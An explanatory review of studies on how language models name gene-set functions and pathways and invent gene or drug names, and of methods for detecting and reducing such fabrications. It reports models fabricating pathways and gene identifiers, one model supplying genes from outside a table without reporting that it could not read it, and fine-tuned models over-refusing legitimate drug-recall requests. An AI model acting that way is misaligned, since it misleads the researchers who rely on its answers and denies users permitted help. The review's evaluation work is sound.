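The standard method is enrichment analysis, which compares the list with the known members of each pathway in a database and tests whether the overlap is larger than expected by chance. Suppose the database covers 12,120 genes, a pathway has 100 members and the list has 20 genes. A random list would share 20 × 100 / 12,120 ≈ 0.17 genes with the pathway on average, and three or more only about 0.06% of the time. Three shared genes are therefore good evidence of a connection, though researchers who test thousands of pathways must correct for chance matches.

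One reason to ask a language model about a list of genes is convenience, since the answer takes seconds and comes with an explanation. Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2025) give a better reason in *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*. A list that closely matches a known pathway is often the least interesting, because somebody has already described what those genes do. For a less familiar list, enrichment analysis may find nothing, or only a pathway that covers a few of the genes. The researcher then has to read about the genes and work out what they have in common, and a model has learned from much of the same literature.

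### Does the pathway exist?

In *PathGround*, Ye (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to name three to five KEGG or Reactome pathways for each of 229 gene lists, with a one-sentence reason. The model had no access to a database. A program then checked whether each pathway exists, whether the genes support it and whether the reason is overstated. Ye also tested whether small changes to some of the lists altered the answers.

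All the lists came from the databases' records, so Ye knew which pathways they represented. Most (162) contained genes from a single pathway. Another 33 included some unrelated genes, 14 combined two pathways, 14 had a few "decoy" genes from a well-known pathway among a larger group from a less well-known one, and 6 imitated the results of a real experiment.

To check existence, the program compares the model's title with those of 314 KEGG and 1,593 Reactome pathways. It ignores capitals, punctuation and generic words such as "pathway", and recognises a few common aliases. A title counts as real if its match score with some entry is at least 0.62. The score is:

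- 1 if the two titles are the same after this clean-up
- 0.92 if one title contains the other and J is at least 0.4
- 0.55J + 0.45O otherwise

J is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of different words in both titles combined. O is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the shorter title.

Only 30 of GPT-4.1's 1,019 claims failed this check, an average of 3.3% per list. Several of the 30 were real pathways under another name. For example, the model spelled out the abbreviation in KEGG's "PPAR signaling pathway", so the two titles shared no distinctive word.

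The true rate of fabrication could be somewhat above the 3.3% that Ye gives as an upper bound, because the matching can also accept invented names. A "lunar apoptosis pathway" would score 0.92 against the real title "Apoptosis", since it contains that title and J is 1/2. GPT-4.1 is unlikely to have written anything so implausible, but a subtler invention could pass in the same way. When Ye required exact matches, the share of pathways counted as real fell from 96.7% to 83.1%. Most of that difference probably comes from harmless variations in wording, but some could come from invented names.

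For comparison, Ye ran the same checks on pathway names from three other sources. The first drew titles at random from the databases. The second, the "closed-book baseline", was a simple program that linked well-known genes to 39 common pathway titles and otherwise gave vague phrases such as "metabolic reprogramming pathway". The third was enrichment analysis.

| Source of the names | Real pathway | Supported by the genes | Real but unsupported | Not found |
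|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | 100% | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0% |
| Closed-book baseline | 82.2% | 60.5% | 21.7% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.7% | 70.8% | 25.9% | 3.3% |
| Enrichment analysis | 100% | 97.9% | 2.1% | 0% |

If existence were the only test, random titles would beat GPT-4.1.

### Do the genes support it?

Let G be the list of genes in the question and P the members of the pathway that the model named. Ye counts the claim as supported if

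|G ∩ P| ≥ 3, and either Pr[X ≥ |G ∩ P|] ≤ 0.05 or |G ∩ P| / |G| ≥ 0.08

|G ∩ P| is the number of genes the two have in common. The probability is the one from enrichment analysis, where X is the overlap that a random list of the same length would have. In words, the list must share at least three genes with the pathway, and the overlap must be either statistically significant or at least 8% of the list.

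In this test, a claim is supported whenever the overlap is three or more genes, because the longest list has 32 genes and three shared genes therefore always make up more than 8% of a list. That is why a stricter significance threshold of 0.01 made no difference to GPT-4.1's score.

One of the decoy lists has 15 genes from the TCA cycle, a series of reactions that cells use to extract energy from nutrients, together with *IFNA8*, *STAT1* and *SOCS5*, which belong to a pathway involved in interferon responses. One of GPT-4.1's answers was "Interferon Signaling". Reactome has a pathway with that title, so the claim passes the existence check. But only two genes on the list are members of it, so the claim fails on the three-gene minimum. (It would meet the 8% condition, as two genes are at least 10% of the list.)

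This verdict is a little harsh, because the interferon link was real and a biologist might also mention it as a side issue. But interferon poorly describes a list made up mostly of TCA-cycle genes, and four of the model's five answers for this list were unsupported. In a clearer case, GPT-4.1 was given a list of genes from the Notch and IL-17 pathways and named an antigen presentation pathway that included none of them.

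GPT-4.1's unsupported answers were mostly well-known pathways. "Ubiquitin mediated proteolysis" came up 23 times and "MAPK signaling" 12 times. These pathways share genes with many others, so a couple of familiar gene symbols are enough to make them sound plausible. The genes supported 79.4% of the model's claims on lists drawn from KEGG and 58.8% on lists from Reactome. The model tended to answer with short KEGG-style names even when the genes came from a more specific Reactome pathway with different members.

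The support rate depends heavily on the three-gene minimum. With a minimum of two, GPT-4.1's rate rises to 84.6%, and with five it falls to 49.9%. But the gap between the existence and support rates remained under all 48 combinations of thresholds that Ye tried.

The task probably encouraged unsupported answers, because the model had to name at least three pathways even if every gene came from the same one. It gave four or five on average. Enrichment analysis returned five pathways for each gene list, and nearly all passed the support check, which shows that enough supported pathways existed. But enrichment analysis uses the same pathway member lists as the check, so its high score was almost guaranteed.

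A claim can also fail the check because the database is incomplete. *Application of Large Language Models for Annotating Genes into Reactome Pathways* (Wu, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) counted 545 human genes that were missing from one release of Reactome but present in a later one. A model that placed one of these genes in the right pathway would have got no credit when checked against the earlier release. A claim "unsupported" by the database could therefore still be true.

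Ye's gene lists are also tidier than real ones, which mix genes from many processes and include some that neither database covers. When Ye replaced about 30% of a list with unrelated genes, support fell from 72.1% to 63.2%. Support was higher, at 86.7%, on the six lists that imitate real experiments, but those lists combine closely related pathways with many well-known genes. Support on real data could therefore be higher or lower than 70.8%.

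Finally, GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is the only language model in the test. Newer models may well do better.

### Cautious wording and repeated answers

Ye's third check is for overstated reasons, which describe a pathway as activated, inhibited or causally responsible when the gene list shows only that some of its genes belong to the pathway. A list of genes alone cannot show whether a pathway is switched on.

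GPT-4.1 rarely used such language. Only 1.3% of its reasons made a plain claim of this kind, and another 7.4% combined one with more careful wording such as "involved in". The check works from a list of words, so it misses subtler overstatements such as "plays a central role in". Cautious wording appeared in 93.8% of the reasons for unsupported claims and 91.2% of those for supported ones, so it did not indicate a sound answer. The prompt had told the model to name a pathway only if several of the genes take part in it, and the model seems to have adopted the wording more consistently than it followed the rule.

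To check stability, Ye repeats the question after a small change to the list and compares the two answers using the Jaccard index. This is the number of pathways the answers share divided by the number of distinct pathways across the two. If two answers list five pathways each and share four, the index is 4/6, or 0.67.

| Change to the list | GPT-4.1 | Enrichment analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the genes | 0.68 | 1.00 |
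| Remove 10% of the genes | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Remove 20% of the genes | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Add 10% random genes | 0.79 | 0.95 |

The first row is the most worrying, because the order of the genes carries no information. When the genes were shuffled, GPT-4.1 gave the same set of pathways only 27% of the time. It usually kept the main pathway and replaced a secondary one. Removing a fifth of the genes changed its answers no more than shuffling did, and changed the results of enrichment analysis just as much.

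Ye ran this check on only 60 of the lists for GPT-4.1, including all of the mixed and decoy ones. The temperature was zero, which should make a model's answers nearly repeatable, but answers from models on a company's servers can still vary a little. Rerunning the same lists with the genes in their original order would show how much of the change came from shuffling.

A model can give nearly the same answer every time and still be wrong. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of gene activity statistics and asked them to select genes by fixed rules, running each prompt ten times. The answers barely changed between runs. In one task, GPT-5.2 chose the same genes every time, but the Jaccard index between its list and the correct one was only 0.14.

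In another of Riasat's tasks, Claude returned 20 gene identifiers per run that were not in the table. They looked like gene identifiers, and some may be real, since Riasat checked them only against the table. In the simplest task, Claude found none of the right genes, while the other two models found them all, so perhaps it could not read the table properly. If so, it should have reported the problem instead of supplying genes from elsewhere.

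### When the genes have nothing in common

Sometimes the right answer is that a list of genes has no common function. Hu and colleagues tested whether five models could recognise this. They took 100 gene sets from the Gene Ontology, each containing genes assigned to the same process. They then made two altered versions of each set, one with half the genes replaced by random ones and one with all of them replaced.

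GPT-4 declined to name a function for 87% of the random gene sets, and rated its confidence as medium or high for 96% of the real ones. The other models (GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Mixtral Instruct and Llama 2 70B) often gave confident answers for random sets. GPT-3.5 was about as good as GPT-4 at naming the real sets, so identifying what genes do and detecting that they are unrelated seem to be separate abilities.

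The prompt made it easy to decline, because it included an instruction to answer "system of unrelated proteins" if the model had no confidence in a name. Ye's prompt had no such option. All five models are from 2023 or early 2024, so the differences between them matter less now than the method.

Enrichment analysis, the standard tool, found no significant function for 73% of the random sets, so GPT-4 appeared to do better. But with the correction Hu and colleagues used, a well-calibrated test should find a significant function in only about 5% of random sets, not 27%. GPT-4's advantage may therefore come partly from how they set up the comparison.

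On a larger sample of 1,000 real gene sets, 60% of GPT-4's names were close in meaning to the official ones. Hu and colleagues' main figure of 73% also includes names that were correct but broader, such as "lipid metabolism and trafficking" for genes that inhibit the breakdown of one kind of fat. They scored names by similarity of meaning, which can't distinguish an invented name from a real one that doesn't fit.

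They also gave GPT-4 300 groups of genes from real experiments. It named a function for 135 of them, while enrichment analysis found one for 229, though often based on only a few genes. Such a small overlap can be statistically significant without showing what the group as a whole does. In one group of 16, for example, the most significant result was "negative regulation of pancreatic juice secretion", because the group included three of the five genes with that label.

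GPT-4 labelled the same group "regulation of cullin–RING ubiquitin ligase complexes", which fits much better, and connected all 16 genes to it. However, Hu and colleagues counted the supporting genes from GPT-4's own explanation, which described four of them as not interacting with these complexes directly. Ye's check is stricter in this respect because it involves looking up each gene rather than relying on the explanation.

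Four scientists also checked 403 sentences from GPT-4's explanations and verified 88% of them. Most of the rest were speculation about what a gene might do rather than invented names, and 15 assigned a gene the wrong function.

### Connections within a pathway

A model can name the right pathway but be wrong about how it works. In *Benchmarking biochemical networks generated by large language models*, Tewari, Dahl and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Pro-Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 the genes from three signalling networks that experts had assembled by hand, and asked which genes activate or inhibit which others. The networks describe the growth of heart muscle cells, the activation of fibroblasts (cells that produce connective tissue) and the response of heart cells to stretching.

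The models reproduced between 24% and 65% of the experts' connections. They did well on famous signalling pathways that many cells share, and worse on gene regulation in a particular type of cell.

Tewari and colleagues then used the networks to simulate experiments, such as exposing heart cells to a hormone. The models' networks predicted 6–33% of the results correctly, compared with 77–95% for the experts' networks. The simulations used only the models' connections that the experts had also included, so the failures came from missing connections rather than wrong ones. Adding the models' other connections back helped substantially only in the fibroblast network.

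The study changed considerably before it appeared in the journal *eLife* in July 2026. *Benchmarking of signaling networks generated by large language models* (Tewari, Dahl and Saucerman, 2025), the first version, tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7. Two reviewers raised objections, which Tewari and colleagues answered publicly.

| Objection | Response |
|---|---|
| The models are out of date. | They repeated the tests with newer ones. |
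| Three signalling networks are too few. | They added the core metabolism of the bacterium *E. coli*. |
| The results count the connections that models find but not the wrong ones they add. | They added measures that include wrong connections. |
| The lists contain only genes that belong in the network. | They kept the lists, because nobody can be sure that a gene plays no part in a network. |
| Simulations with so many parameters can produce any result. | They rejected this, because they had not fitted the simulations to the data. |

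The fourth response is only partly convincing. Ye added genes from outside a pathway and still learned something useful, namely that the model's answers got worse. The test also required at least one connection for every gene, so a model could not leave out a gene it had no information about.

The third objection led to a warning that a high share of correct answers can be misleading. The heart-muscle network has 106 elements, so there are 106² = 11,236 possible connections, of which the experts included 191. A model that proposed no connections would agree with the experts on 98.3% of them. Precision, the share of a model's proposed connections that the experts also included, is more informative, and Gemini's was generally much higher than the other two models'. Precision may still underrate the models, because some of the extra connections could be real ones that the experts missed or that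 researchers discovered later.

The newer models did only slightly better than the old ones, which had reproduced 24–58% of the connections and predicted 5–26% of the experimental results. The comparison is inexact because Tewari and colleagues also changed the format of the answers. *ReconBench* (Amanfu, 2026) repeated part of the original study and recovered a similar share of the experts' connections. It traced the main failure to a mismatch in how the answers were extracted, not to the models' reasoning.

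In the *E. coli* test, the models reproduced 64–91% of the reactions, probably because researchers have written so much about this bacterium. Most of the models' networks still failed in growth simulations, either because they had no workable solution or because they predicted no growth on any of the nutrients tested.

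## How can a fabricated name be detected?

The simplest way to detect a fabricated name is to look it up in a registry. This requires no access to the model and works equally well on confident and hesitant answers. Other methods look for signs of uncertainty in the model or use a second model as a check. They can cover things that no registry lists, but they make many errors on long medical answers.

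### Looking up a name step by step

Suppose a model writes, "Patients with low *BVES* expression responded to Tylenol and ABT-199 but not to dimicillin." (The sentence is made up.) Only dimicillin is invented, but a search of approved gene symbols and WHO's drug names would find none of the four names. A more careful check goes like this:

1. Find every name in the answer and note its type. Here there are one gene and three drugs.
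2. Resolve brands, codes and old symbols. Tylenol is paracetamol, ABT-199 is venetoclax, and *BVES* is now *POPDC1*.
3. Look up each resolved name in the registry for its type. Paracetamol, venetoclax and *POPDC1* are all there, and dimicillin is not.
4. Investigate each miss by trying other spellings, neighbouring registries and recent papers. For dimicillin, this turns up only the research that invented it.
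5. Check what the answer claims about the names that passed. In this case, has anyone linked low *POPDC1* expression to a response to either drug?

A program that finds names by searching the text for entries on a list will miss invented ones, because they are not on the list. For example, *How to Detect and Defeat Molecular Mirage* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of 97,219 chemical terms to pick out the terms in models' answers about molecules. A search with such a list would miss dimicillin. The way Li, Lv and colleagues built the list is better suited to finding invented names. They showed a language model ten examples and had it label the chemical terms in database texts. A model can label dimicillin as a drug from the context, whether or not it exists.

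For drugs, two databases help with the second step. RxNorm, from the US National Library of Medicine, links American brand names to generic ones, and PubChem, a large public database of chemicals, lists many company codes as synonyms.

| Type of name | Where to look first | Where to look after a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | WHO's list of INNs; RxNorm for American brands | PubChem, clinical trial registries, other countries' lists of medicines |
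| Human gene | HGNC's symbol checker | NCBI Gene, especially for "LOC" labels |
| Bacterium | LPSN | NCBI's taxonomy database, recent papers |
| Fungus | Index Fungorum or MycoBank | NCBI's taxonomy database, recent papers |
| Virus | The list of the International Committee on Taxonomy of Viruses | NCBI's taxonomy database, recent papers |
| Pathway | KEGG and Reactome | Gene Ontology, review articles |

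### False alarms and false passes

Looking up a name in a registry wrongly flags it as fabricated when the name is real but the registry lacks it or lists it in another form. This can happen with new compounds that have only a code and with renamed genes. An old or incomplete copy of a registry has the same effect. Ye checked the pathways that GPT-4.1 named in answers against a 2021 copy of KEGG and a 2022 copy of Reactome, and left out pathways with fewer than eight genes, so a real pathway could fail the check because it was too new or too small.

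An invented name can wrongly pass a check if it matches the name of something else. Gene symbols are especially prone to this because they are short. There are only 17,576 possible three-letter strings, and they are used for genes in many species, old gene aliases and ordinary abbreviations. Comparing the full record with the answer, including the species and the gene's descriptive name, helps catch these false matches.

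Loose matching can also let fabricated names pass. A program that tolerates small differences in spelling might accept "Zolpimistine", an apparently nonexistent sleeping pill from an Olmo 3 answer, because it resembles the real brand Zolpimist. Loose matching is safer for pathway titles, which vary in wording, than for drug names, where a few letters can distinguish two medicines.

A general web search is a poor substitute for a registry. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) generated fictitious drug and disease names from three-letter pieces of real ones. One of the drug names, "Alumil", is also the name of a Greek aluminium company, so a search for it returns many results, none of them about a drug.

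Even a correct match only establishes that the name exists, not that it fits the question, as Ye's random pathway titles showed.

### Why many alarms are false

When invented names are rare, even a small rate of false alarms can make most alarms false. Suppose models' answers contain 1,000 names, of which 30 are invented. Lookup catches 98% of the invented names but also flags 4% of the real ones. That gives about 29 true alarms (0.98 × 30) and 39 false ones (0.04 × 970), so only 43% of the alarms are correct.

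In general, if *p* is the share of names that are invented, *s* the share of those that the check catches and *f* the share of real names that it flags, then

share of alarms that are correct = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

The next table keeps the same check and changes only how common invented names are.

| Invented names per 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
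| 3 | 3 | 40 | 7% |
| 30 | 29 | 39 | 43% |
| 100 | 98 | 36 | 73% |
| 300 | 294 | 28 | 91% |

A check that seems excellent on a test full of fictitious names may therefore raise mostly false alarms in ordinary use. It can still save a lot of work, since in the example with 30 invented names, a person has to investigate 68 names instead of 1,000, and fewer than one in 1,000 of the names that pass are invented. Resolving aliases more thoroughly also helps. If it halved the false alarms, 60% of the remaining alarms would be correct.

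Automatically deleting every flagged name would be a mistake because it would remove more real names than invented ones, and most of the real names would be new or obscure.

### Asking the same question several times

If a model has no knowledge of a gene, it may describe the gene differently each time someone asks. Semantic entropy measures this variation. It groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other, and then measures how widely they spread across the groups. *HalluScan* (2026) gives a simple version of the formula:

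H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group *k*. A model asked ten times what an invented gene does might place it in heart muscle four times, in the immune system three times, in DNA repair twice and in the kidney once. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 1.28. The maximum for ten answers is log 10, or 2.30, so the normalised score is 0.56. If all ten answers agreed, the score would be 0.

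Some versions of semantic entropy also need the model's probabilities. The one in *OpenHalDet* (2026) weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, and many companies do not release these probabilities. *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (2025) avoids this by only counting answers. It asks each question about a medical image 15 times and discards the question if the entropy is above a threshold. The two thresholds it tries, 0.3 and 0.6 with base-10 logarithms, correspond to about two and four equally common meanings.

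Outsiders can calculate semantic entropy for commercial products. *Do No Harm?* (2026) asked medical chatbots on the web each diagnostic question five times, then calculated semantic entropy and three other scores. One of those three measures how similar the answer is to the patient's case, and low similarity is a warning sign. That score is unlikely to catch an invented antibiotic in an answer about an infection, because the answer would still be on topic.

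Semantic entropy does much worse on long medical answers than on short trivia answers. The best comparison is by Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They tested several methods on Llama 3.3 70B's long answers to medical prompts from HealthBench and on its short answers to trivia questions.

| Method | AUC, trivia | AUC, medical | Share of fabrications caught, medical |
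|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.81 | 0.60 | 26% |
| Perplexity | 0.81 | 0.64 | 24% |
| Token entropy | 0.84 | 0.65 | 24% |
| Linear probe | 0.95 | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with adapters | 0.98 | 0.91 | 71% |

The AUC is the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen fabrication a higher score than a randomly chosen correct item, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The last column shows how many fabrications each method caught while wrongly flagging 10% of the correct items. "Fabrication" has a wider meaning here than elsewhere because it includes real names and dates in the wrong place.

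### Token probabilities

Perplexity and token entropy, the next two methods in the table, use the probabilities a model computes as it writes. Perplexity is high when the model chose a token it had given a low probability, and token entropy is high when many tokens were about equally likely. Both take little compute because they need only one answer. But a low probability can also mean that there were several good ways to continue the sentence, which probably happens more in long answers than in trivia.

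Probabilities are better at revealing unfamiliar names in text that the model reads. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, used fictitious statements such as "Alumil is indicated for the treatment of reticers". In a later version of the paper, they report the average probability that 21 open models gave to the statements' key terms. Llama 3.3 70B gave them an average probability of 0.385 in true medical statements, 0.370 in false ones and 0.034 in those with invented names.

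The difference in probability between real and invented names is large, but between true and false statements it is tiny. A low probability therefore suggests that a name is unfamiliar, not that a claim is false, and an obscure real drug would presumably get one too. Because their affixes are familiar, names like dimicillin may be harder to detect than these invented names were.

### Asking the model itself, or another one

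A user can also ask a model how familiar a name is. The best biomedical result comes from the test of fictitious bacteria, in which GPT-5-nano rejected 99.5% of the names but also classed many real species as unknown.

It is probably best to ask a model about a suspect name in a new conversation. Dies and colleagues gave models prompts that presented invented statements about cities as true. The typical model then rejected 51% of the true statements it had previously accepted, compared with 27% when the added statements came from well-known fiction.

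A second model can judge whether an answer treats a name as real. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this fairly reliably in the dimicillin experiment, where the researchers already knew which drugs were fictitious. To detect an unknown fabrication, the judge must also determine whether the named drug, gene or pathway exists, which requires a registry or a web search.

*DAHL* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early biomedical system of this kind. GPT-4o splits a long answer into single claims, and a model with web access judges each one true or false. The system rated about 94% of the claims in GPT-4o's own answers as true. But a true-or-false judgment can miss an invented drug. The judge might accept "Dimicillin is unsafe for people with a penicillin allergy" because it sounds like sensible advice, even though no such drug exists.

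Obeso and colleagues tested a newer judge, Claude Sonnet 4 with web search, on paraphrased Wikipedia passages in which they had planted 904 errors. The judge caught 81% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the items they had not changed. At those rates, it would raise about 24 true alarms and 153 false ones for the 1,000 names in the earlier example. Results could be better or worse for biomedical names, and later judges probably do better.

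### Probes of a model's internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. Obeso and colleagues trained theirs on long model answers in which the same Claude judge had labeled each name, date or citation as supported or not. The probe learns to predict these labels from the activity at each token, and each item receives the highest score among its tokens. The simplest version, the linear probe, leaves the language model unchanged. The more accurate version adds small trainable parts called adapters, which can slightly alter the model's answers.

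The results on medical prompts are encouraging because the researchers did not train the probes on HealthBench. But in the example with 1,000 names, a probe that catches 71% of fabrications and flags 10% of correct items would raise 21 true alarms and 97 false ones, so only 18% of its alarms would be correct. Obeso and colleagues consider the probes too unreliable for high-stakes use.

A probe may also learn from its training labels to flag obscure names as fabricated. Obeso and colleagues counted an item as a fabrication if the judge found too little information about it, so a real compound with almost no presence on the web would get the same label as an invented one.

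Invented names cause particular trouble for probes that try to separate true statements from false ones. In the first version of their paper, from November 2025, Dies and colleagues trained a probe on the activity of 16 open models to separate true statements from all others, including those with invented names. They then relabelled the statements with invented names as true and retrained the probe. In medicine, 12.2% of its judgements changed, compared with only 1.3% when they relabelled statements from fiction instead.

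This means that a probe's classification of statements about real medicines can depend on how its developers label statements about invented ones. The language models stayed the same throughout, so reading about an invented drug did not alter what they had learned. The best solution is probably a third category for statements that are neither true nor false, which the type of probe in this study allows.

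The effect looks smaller in the later version of the paper. After the invented medical statements were relabelled, the probe rejected about 3% of the true statements it had previously accepted, compared with 2% for fiction. This measure leaves out other kinds of change, so it is not directly comparable with the 12.2%.

### Errors that a model repeats

Repeated sampling relies on errors varying from one answer to the next. If every sampled answer is that dimicillin is a penicillin, semantic entropy is zero and the answer looks reliable.

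In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well several methods detect such errors. They asked each question once at a temperature of zero and 15 more times with some randomness. If all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing, they called the error self-consistent. The table shows AUCs for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of science questions.

| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
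|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| The model's rating of its own answer | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe plus a probe of a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy was almost certain to fail on these errors, because Tan and colleagues selected them for having no variation in meaning. Every other method also did worse on them, which is more informative. Tan and colleagues also found that errors that vary between samples become rarer as models grow, but repeated errors do not. Sampling may therefore miss a larger share of larger models' errors.

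*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) reports a related problem in long answers. In four Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28–34% lower for unsupported claims that came straight after another unsupported claim than for those that were first in a run. These follow-on claims were also nearly four times as common. However, the comparison leaves out correct claims, so it doesn't show how many of the follow-on errors a detector would miss.

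Nobody seems to have tested directly whether affixes cause this kind of repeated error, because Mo and colleagues ran nearly all their models at a temperature of zero. But for some affixes, the models gave the same drug class with all ten made-up openings, so asking again about the same name probably wouldn't change the answer either.

The objection is therefore convincing for a drug's class, but less so for details. The ending "-cillin" doesn't determine who makes dimicillin, when regulators approved it or what its trials found. A model's answers about these details may vary, unless it borrows them from the same real drug each time. Sampling is thus more useful for checking a drug when the questions ask for such details rather than what the drug is.

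A second model may also be less useful for catching errors based on drug affixes than for catching other repeated errors. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases. But drug affixes follow a public convention that most models have learned, so two models can easily make the same wrong inference about dimicillin. Looking the name up avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what any model has learned.

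### What an outside user can run

Closed models such as GPT and Claude run on their companies' servers, so outsiders can't read their internal activity. Outsiders can still use most of the other detection methods.

| Method | What it requires | Possible with a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Registry lookup | One answer | Yes |
| Semantic entropy from counts | Several answers | Yes |
| Semantic entropy with weights, perplexity, token entropy | Token probabilities | Only if the company provides them |
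| Self-rated knowledge | One more question | Yes |
| Second model as judge | Another model, preferably with web search | Yes |
| Probe of the model that wrote the answer | Internal activity | No |
| Probe of an open model that reads the answer | An open model and the hardware to run it | Yes |

The last option works because an open model's activity also contains information about text it did not write. Obeso and colleagues tested their probes on answers from other models, and the AUC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the probed model's own answers. However, all five models were open. Every probe also did worse on answers from larger models, perhaps because these answers contained correct facts that the smaller models had not learned. Probes of open models may therefore do worse on answers from the strongest closed models.

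## What makes models fabricate less, and at what cost?

Models fabricate less when a prompt allows them to decline, when they are trained to decline, and when they can look things up. The first two remedies can make a model refuse reasonable requests. Looking things up takes longer and depends on sources that may be incomplete or wrong. Few studies have tested any remedy on invented names, so much of the evidence comes from errors about real drugs and genes.

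### Warnings and permission to decline

The easiest remedy is to add a line to the prompt. A warning that some of the information may be wrong reduced errors by a third in Omar's patient cases. The line can also tell the model what to write if it has no good answer. Hu's prompt specified "system of unrelated proteins", and GPT-4 gave that answer for most of the random gene sets. Such lines probably work because they make declining an acceptable way to complete the task, whereas most tests reward guessing. They may not work on weak models. Llama 3 8B reported knowledge of almost as many fictitious bacteria when the prompt offered "NA" as when it did not.

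The most detailed comparison of prompts concerns real drugs. In *When helpfulness backfires* (*npj Digital Medicine*, October 2025), Chen, Gao and colleagues asked five models to write a persuasive letter saying that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that people should take the generic instead. They also tried the reverse. The request makes no sense because the two are the same drug, as with Tylenol and acetaminophen. The models could match such names almost perfectly when asked directly, so they had the information needed to object.

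They rarely used it. Chen and colleagues then added two hints to the prompt. In one, they gave the model permission to reject the request, and in the other, they told it to recall how the two names are related before answering.

| Model | Refusals out of 50, no hints | Refusals out of 50, both hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 21 | 46 |
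| Llama 3 8B | 3 | At least 33 |

Permission alone raised refusals to 32 for GPT-4 and 31 for GPT-4o, but made little difference to the Llama models. With both hints, GPT-4 and GPT-4o also explained that the two names meant the same drug. Llama 3 8B mostly refused without giving that reason, so a patient would still believe there were two drugs.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the recall hint requires the prompt writer to know in advance which fact exposes the mistake. With dimicillin, there is no fact to recall. The nearest equivalent would be to tell the model to consider whether each drug exists, but a familiar affix could still mislead it.

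### Training models to refuse

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further on chosen examples, can make such behaviour permanent. Chen and colleagues collected 300 good answers that GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had given with both hints in the prompt. They then trained GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B to give similar answers without the hints. Training the Llama model took less than an hour on two graphics processors, which they estimated would cost under $10 to rent.

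After training, GPT-4o mini refused all 100 test requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training examples, up from 12, and gave the right reason in 79, up from 5. Llama 3 8B refused 99, up from 30, and gave the right reason in 70, up from none. Both models also improved on requests about singers, writers and places with two names, so they had learned something more general than a list of drugs.

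The tuned models may have learned, in part, simply to refuse more. Chen and colleagues also gave them 20 legitimate requests, ten of them based on real drug safety recalls by the US Food and Drug Administration. GPT-4o mini complied with 15 and Llama 3 8B with 12. The tuned models refused more often than the original ones, explaining that the request might be unrealistic.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the training did not lead to over-rejection, which seems generous given that the model complied with only 15 of 20 legitimate requests. Refusing a quarter of such requests would annoy most users, and dismissing a real drug recall could do harm. The sample is also so small that the true compliance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Scores on ten standard benchmarks hardly changed, but those tests mostly measure knowledge and reasoning and would not reveal over-rejection.

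Nobody seems to have checked whether this training helps with fictitious drugs. It teaches a model to use facts it already has, but to reject dimicillin, the model must detect that it has no facts about that name. Training on made-up names would be more direct, but the model might then learn to reject any unfamiliar name.

### From a question to a database and back

A model that can consult a database doesn't need to remember whether a gene exists. *GeneGPT*, from 2023, is an early example and shows the steps clearly. It used Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, with a prompt that explained how to query NCBI's databases and gave a few worked examples. One question was what the gene associated with the DNA variant rs1241371358 does:

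1. The model splits the question in two and starts with which gene the variant is associated with.
2. It writes a web request for the variant's record, followed by an arrow.
3. A program stops the model at the arrow, sends the request and pastes the record into the text.
4. The model reads the record and writes down the gene, *LRRC23*.
5. It writes a second request, this time for the gene's record, and the program pastes that in too.
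6. The model answers that the gene is "predicted to be active in cytosol", the fluid inside a cell.

The answer counted as correct, although it says where the gene's product works rather than what it does.

On nine kinds of genomics question, *GeneGPT* scored 0.83 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.12 for the ChatGPT of the time and 0.44 for Microsoft's Bing, which could search the web. Bing scored almost zero on questions about DNA variants and sequences. It did better than *GeneGPT* at linking genes to diseases (0.84 against 0.66), probably because many web pages describe these associations. A database is therefore most useful for the arbitrary details that models reproduce least accurately.

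These questions were all about real genes, variants and sequences. The scores therefore don't show whether a model reports an empty database result or falls back on a guess, which is what matters when the gene is invented.

### Checking an answer after writing it

*GeneAgent* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses databases to check the model's answer after it is written. GPT-4 first names the biological process that a set of genes shares and explains its choice. The system then splits this answer into separate claims and uses the gene symbols in each claim to query up to 18 databases. It labels each claim supported, partially supported or refuted, and revises the answer. It checks the process name twice, once by itself and once with the explanation.

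GeneAgent examined 15,903 claims across 1,106 gene sets. It found 84% supported, 1% partially supported and 8% refuted, and reached no clear decision on most of the rest. It revised 703 of the 794 sets with at least one claim that lacked full support. Human reviewers judged 92% of its decisions on 132 claims correct. They assessed whether each decision followed from the evidence GeneAgent had retrieved, so a claim could pass both GeneAgent's check and theirs and still be wrong if the database was wrong.

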